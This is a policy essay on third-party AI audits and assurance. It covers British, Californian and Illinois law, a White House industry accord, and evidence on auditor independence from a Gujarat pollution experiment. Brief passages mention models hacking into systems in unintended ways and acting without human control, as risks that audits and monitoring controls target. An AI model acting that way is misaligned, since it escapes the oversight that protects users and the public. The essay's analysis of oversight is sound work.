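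The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its approach in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "Assurance" is the British term for any work that gives people reason to trust an AI system, from a single bias test to a full audit. The department had estimated that more than 500 firms in Britain already sold some form of it. Buyers have little way of telling the good firms from the bad, so assurance is also a market for lemons. A school that can't judge a chatbot, for example, probably can't judge the person it hires to test it.

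The government considered certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It judged that certifying methods and accrediting firms would be premature, because both depend on technical standards that nobody has settled. Certifying a method of comparing fluent speakers with language learners, for example, would require setting the sample size, the measure and the kind of question, and possibly revising all three a year later. An assessor's skills last longer, because a statistician who can work out how many learners to sample can still do so after the chatbot's underlying model changes.

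The roadmap therefore begins with a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information developers should give assessors. Certification or registration of assessors would come later. The government announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

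Certifying assessors does not certify the chatbot itself, though. The school would still have to commission and pay for a test, and persuade the supplier to cooperate, because the roadmap gives assessors no right to inspect anything. A voluntary profession also has trouble disciplining its members. An AI assessor who broke a voluntary code could drop the logo and carry on selling audits, whereas a doctor who loses their licence must stop practising.

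### SB 813: from legal protection to a piece of evidence

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally went much further than the law that passed. It began as a full certification scheme, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and to withdraw certificates from any that fell short. Each body would have needed a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that act without human control.

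Developers would have had a strong reason to apply. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, and the model had been certified at the time, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care. The person suing normally has to prove carelessness anyway, but the presumption would have made that harder.

As a rough example, suppose a developer has a one-in-five chance each year of facing a $10 million claim, and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. If the presumption cut the chance of losing to 20 per cent, it would save the developer an average of $400,000 a year. A certificate that cost $300,000 a year would then be worth buying even if no customer cared about it. If a court merely took the certificate into account, and the chance of losing fell only to 35 per cent, the average saving would be $100,000 a year and the developer would need another reason to apply.

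If several private bodies could grant this protection, developers would prefer whichever was easiest to satisfy, and an undeserved certificate would leave injured people worse off than no certificate. The attorney general could have set minimum requirements and refused to renew a lax body's designation, but probably only after some harm had occurred. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a state commission.

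The June 2026 version came closest to what the school district needs. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards. A *minimum compliance standard* would cover what a system needed to comply with state law. An *advanced safety standard* would identify systems that went substantially further and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". Auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards could become independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors of AI that a government has designated or licensed.

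For the advanced tier, the commission had to include criteria for an AI system "in operation", among them its efficacy, its reliability and whether the risk was appropriate given its intended purpose and the people it affected. For the tutoring chatbot, that would have meant asking whether it taught fractions acceptably to the pupils who used it, including those still learning English. Each published standard had to name the kind of system or use it covered, so the commission could have written one for tutoring. It never wrote any standards, so it is impossible to know whether that one would have included a maximum error rate.

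On 1 July, with McNerney's agreement, the committee proposed amendments that moved the minimum standard towards the design of a company's internal controls. The bill the governor signed on 9 September no longer included the commission or either tier. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, what they must show, and when they should lose the title.

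The law defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is much closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to a test of the chatbot. An IVO must be able to assess the risks of AI systems, so it might be well qualified to test the chatbot's answers if a supplier asked. But no state standard would specify what it had to measure or how good the answers had to be.

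Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the law states that no company needs an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and sources of funding, but the report need not include the results of any audit.

The legal protection has shrunk to one sentence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a pupil who mentions self-harm, and the parents sue. The supplier can cite its audit, but the court would also consider any objection from the parents, such as that the auditor checked whether the supplier had a procedure for such messages but never read the chatbot's replies.

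This seems fairer to injured people than the original presumption, but it makes an audit less attractive to a supplier, and perhaps even risky. The sentence refers to any audit that someone has performed, whether or not the company passed, so the parents could also cite an unfavourable report. A supplier that never commissioned an audit has no such report. The wording also creates another difficulty for courts, because the agency must consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs but is not required by the law to adopt a particular standard for audits.

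### California's register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, deals with the much larger group of auditors who are not IVOs. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and auditors must show their registration number in advertisements.

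To register, an auditor gives its contact details, lists the state laws it audits against and any certifications it holds, describes its services in up to 500 words, and supplies a written procedure that explains its standards and the basis for any claims about accuracy. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The auditor's team must collectively have the skills for the job, but the law requires no examination and, unlike ISO/IEC 42006, no minimum experience. Nobody confirms an auditor's competence before it starts work, so in ISO/IEC terms registration falls well short of accreditation, though an IVO's designation comes closer.

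The rules on independence are more demanding. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company in which it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit;
- let a member of the audit team seek a job with the client during the audit.

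An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text lets them start negotiating a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead of this list, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board.

The ban on auditing one's own work applies only to audits of compliance with state law. It would be awkward for a company like AIUC, which helps suppliers fix their safeguards and then tests them, but a private certificate such as AIUC-1 would probably fall outside it. A supplier could therefore choose between a registered auditor and an unregistered private certifier, and many buyers would not notice the difference.

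After each covered audit, the auditor must give the audited company a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that it did not assess. The auditor must also suggest remedies for the faults it found, where appropriate. A school district would learn a good deal from the report, but the law requires the auditor to give it only to the company. The public can look up the auditor and its procedure, and can report misconduct, but cannot see the findings. A district that wants the report should require it in the contract.

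### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois has done the opposite of California by requiring audits without first creating a register of auditors. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, these developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on that framework, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

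The auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all the materials it needs. Its report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material departures from the law's requirements, with the reasons for them and, where applicable, recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to carry out the framework;
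- the people who did the audit, the methods they used, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

In these audits, the auditor mainly examines the developer's conduct, although DLA Piper's headline phrase, "third-party audits of AI models", makes them sound like product tests. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to have a named executive approve the release of any model that scores above 60. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the model scored 65, and that the executive approved the release. If 60 was a dangerously high limit, the auditor may say so in its recommendations, but the developer has probably still complied. Suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can also set their own limits.

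The auditor also has few rules of its own to follow. Illinois requires it to use generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Two auditors could therefore examine the same developer in good faith and do very different amounts of work.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may first make any redactions it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives a state body the right to see the full report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain it later by other legal means.

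Despite these weaknesses, Illinois has gone further than any other state. A developer will have to pay an outside auditor to check whether it follows its own framework, and then publish at least a summary of the findings. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for a repeat. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see the examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal claim to such material if it bears on the framework.

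The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine features of both states' laws. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications, and suspend those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it, so a limit of 60 that should have been 40 would count as a fault. The public would get periodic summaries of the combined findings. Virginia has been more cautious, and its SB 384 requires state officials to study the feasibility and effects of an IVO system.

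### The White House accord

The most prominent AI companies made their own promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

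The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the text:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
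2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The layers resemble the way large companies check their finances, with staff who apply the rules, internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. This arrangement has a clear advantage over an ordinary evaluation contract because the external auditor reports to directors who did not build the model. Independent directors also care about the company's share price, but they have less reason to play down a bad finding than an engineer who wants to release the model next week.

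The accord had no timetable until the White House published one on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company has promised that by 31 December 2026 it will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

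The auditors will therefore start a month before the companies must have even minimum standards for the things the auditors are checking. This could be useful if an auditor points out gaps while the standards are still in draft. It could also damage the auditor's independence, because an auditor that helps write a standard may later have to judge its own advice.

No law enforces the accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". In June, he had called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft.

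The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who may conduct an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai cites a firm that helped to design the controls, agreed to a narrow scope and then issued a favourable report. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. It certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001 and audits agents for AIUC-1. The objection is still correct, and adopting California's ban on auditing one's own work would be an easy way to address part of it.

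None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The findings go to the board committee, which may keep them private. A buyer might learn from a press release that a well-known firm has audited a developer, but not what the firm was allowed to examine or what it found.

### Compulsion for catastrophes, choice for everything else

The most binding schemes are the least relevant to the school district's questions. Illinois requires audits of how developers manage catastrophic risks. The federal draft would require audits of the same small group of companies. The accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. Its reference to "alignment" is broader. A developer could count unfair treatment of language learners as a failure of alignment, but is not required to.

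If a supplier builds the tutoring chatbot on a model from one of the six companies, the district could read the redacted Illinois report in 2028 and learn that the developer had tested the model for dangerous knowledge of biology, as it said it would. That might be reassuring, but the district would still not know how well the model explains fractions, or which pupils it explains them well to. DLA Piper says it is not yet clear how far the published reports will affect companies that build on the audited models, or their customers.

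Britain and California do not limit the subject of an audit in this way. A British assessor could test any chatbot for bias. In California, a covered audit could concern any state law that requires controls for an AI system, which might include a law against discrimination as well as one on catastrophic risk. Under a discrimination law, the auditor would check whether the supplier had a sensible process for finding and correcting unequal treatment. But in both places a supplier with something to hide can decline to be audited.

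California's legislators have tried to require audits that address more everyday harms. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version of SB 503 would have required outside audits of bias in healthcare AI, but a later version dropped them. SB 243, on companion chatbots, lost its audit requirement before it became law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of large developers. One version of AB 1064, a bill to keep harmful companion chatbots away from children, would have made developers hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

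As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, but several proposals were pending. AB 1018 would require audits of systems that help make "consequential decisions" about people, and two other bills would require audits of companion chatbots.

Catastrophic risk is a reasonable place to start requiring audits, because the possible harm is enormous, it would fall on people who never chose the product, and only a handful of developers need auditing. An unfair tutoring chatbot does far less damage, and thousands of suppliers sell similar products. But the harm to pupils is much easier to measure, so an auditor could assess it more reliably with today's methods.

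### Should standards come first?

Business groups say these laws provide for auditors before setting standards. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called today's AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals, bound by clear standards and accountable for misconduct. Citizen Portal reported that, at a hearing on an earlier version of the bill, the Chamber's witness called it "premature" and warned that a register without standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust.

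New York City's audits give some support to this objection. The auditor that "passed" tools there on very little data would have looked more trustworthy with a state registration number, but its work would have been no better. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many uses of AI none are available.

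Supporters reply that standards develop through practice. At the same hearing, one of them compared AI audits to the audited accounts on which business depends and called the register a good first step. Anthropic made a similar case for testing AI in 2024, writing that the way to learn which standards are appropriate is to try out a system and gather evidence. The history of accounting partly supports this view. American law began to require audited accounts from many public companies in the 1930s, but the profession issued its first formal auditing standards only at the end of that decade, after auditors at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had failed to notice that millions of dollars of its inventory did not exist. Investors bore the cost of learning through practice in that case.

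The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, accepted that there were no reliable standards for tests or for the people who run them, but told legislators that the June version of SB 813 would supply both. It added that a standing commission could update its standards as the technology changed, whereas technical rules written into a law might be obsolete before they took effect.

But the Chamber opposed that version too, unless the legislature amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not master every field in which people use AI, from hospitals to power stations. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. TechNet, one of the associations behind the earlier letter, added that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar schemes, and that companies might have to satisfy several states with conflicting ideas of best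 practice.

These are fair points. Seven people would have relied heavily on their working groups, and a firm that sells the same chatbot in fifty states does not want fifty tests. But the established organisations can be slow, as Europe's late standards for the AI Act show.

Business groups complained that California had no standards for auditors to apply, then opposed the commission that would have written them. The legislature removed the commission but kept the auditors, so the state is about to have registered auditors without agreed tests to run, as the Chamber had warned.

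How much this matters depends on the risk. A fixed standard for misalignment would be premature, and a certificate based on it could be worse than no certificate. But a legislature could require auditors to report a chatbot's error rates on fractions for fluent speakers and language learners, with margins of error, before anyone agrees on how large a gap between the two groups is acceptable.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

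Even a clear numerical standard does not guarantee honest audits. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors every year to measure their pollution. The legal limits were precise, and the state's pollution regulator approved the auditors. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as in most of the schemes for AI.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

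- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

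The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest relative to the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the researchers assigned the factories at random, this is better evidence for outside assessment than the studies of ISO 14001.

Under SB 813, the assessed company may pay its IVO at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. AB 1405 also treats reasonable pay as compatible with independence. These rules stop an auditor from earning more for a favourable report, but it still has a financial reason to please a client that might hire it again. Suppose an audit costs $300,000 and a satisfied client would keep the same auditor for five years. If a critical report makes the client leave after the first year, the auditor loses $1.2 million in future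 fees, even though its pay for that audit did not depend on the result.

California's agency could copy the Gujarat design. Companies that wanted an audit would pay into a fund, the agency would pick an IVO at random from those with the right skills, and a second IVO would repeat a fifth of the tests. If the first IVO reported errors in 3 per cent of 300 answers the tutoring chatbot gave language learners, and the second found them in 15 per cent of a similar sample from the same version, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Repeating a fifth of every audit should add no more than about a fifth to the cost.

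The audits that SB 813 describes would be harder to check than a measurement of smoke particles, because two competent auditors can honestly disagree about whether a company's internal controls are good enough. A second auditor could still confirm that documents exist and that staff followed them, which would catch a first auditor who had barely looked.

The experiment also can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed auditors' reason to please the factories, while repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses gave them a reason to be careful. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get much less than the 80 per cent improvement. Pollution auditing in Gujarat was unusually corrupt, so a profession with more to lose from a scandal may have less room to improve.

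The greatest obstacle in California is that audits are voluntary. Gujarat's factories had to accept the auditor they were given, but a Californian company that drew a strict IVO could cancel the audit and keep selling. Illinois could use the design more easily, because its developers are few and must have an audit every year. Those developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, perhaps one that also works for a rival. The state could let each developer reject one firm for a conflict of interest and draw again.

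In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic suggested that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on the developer it is assessing. But the Illinois law that Anthropic supported leaves each developer to hire its own auditor.
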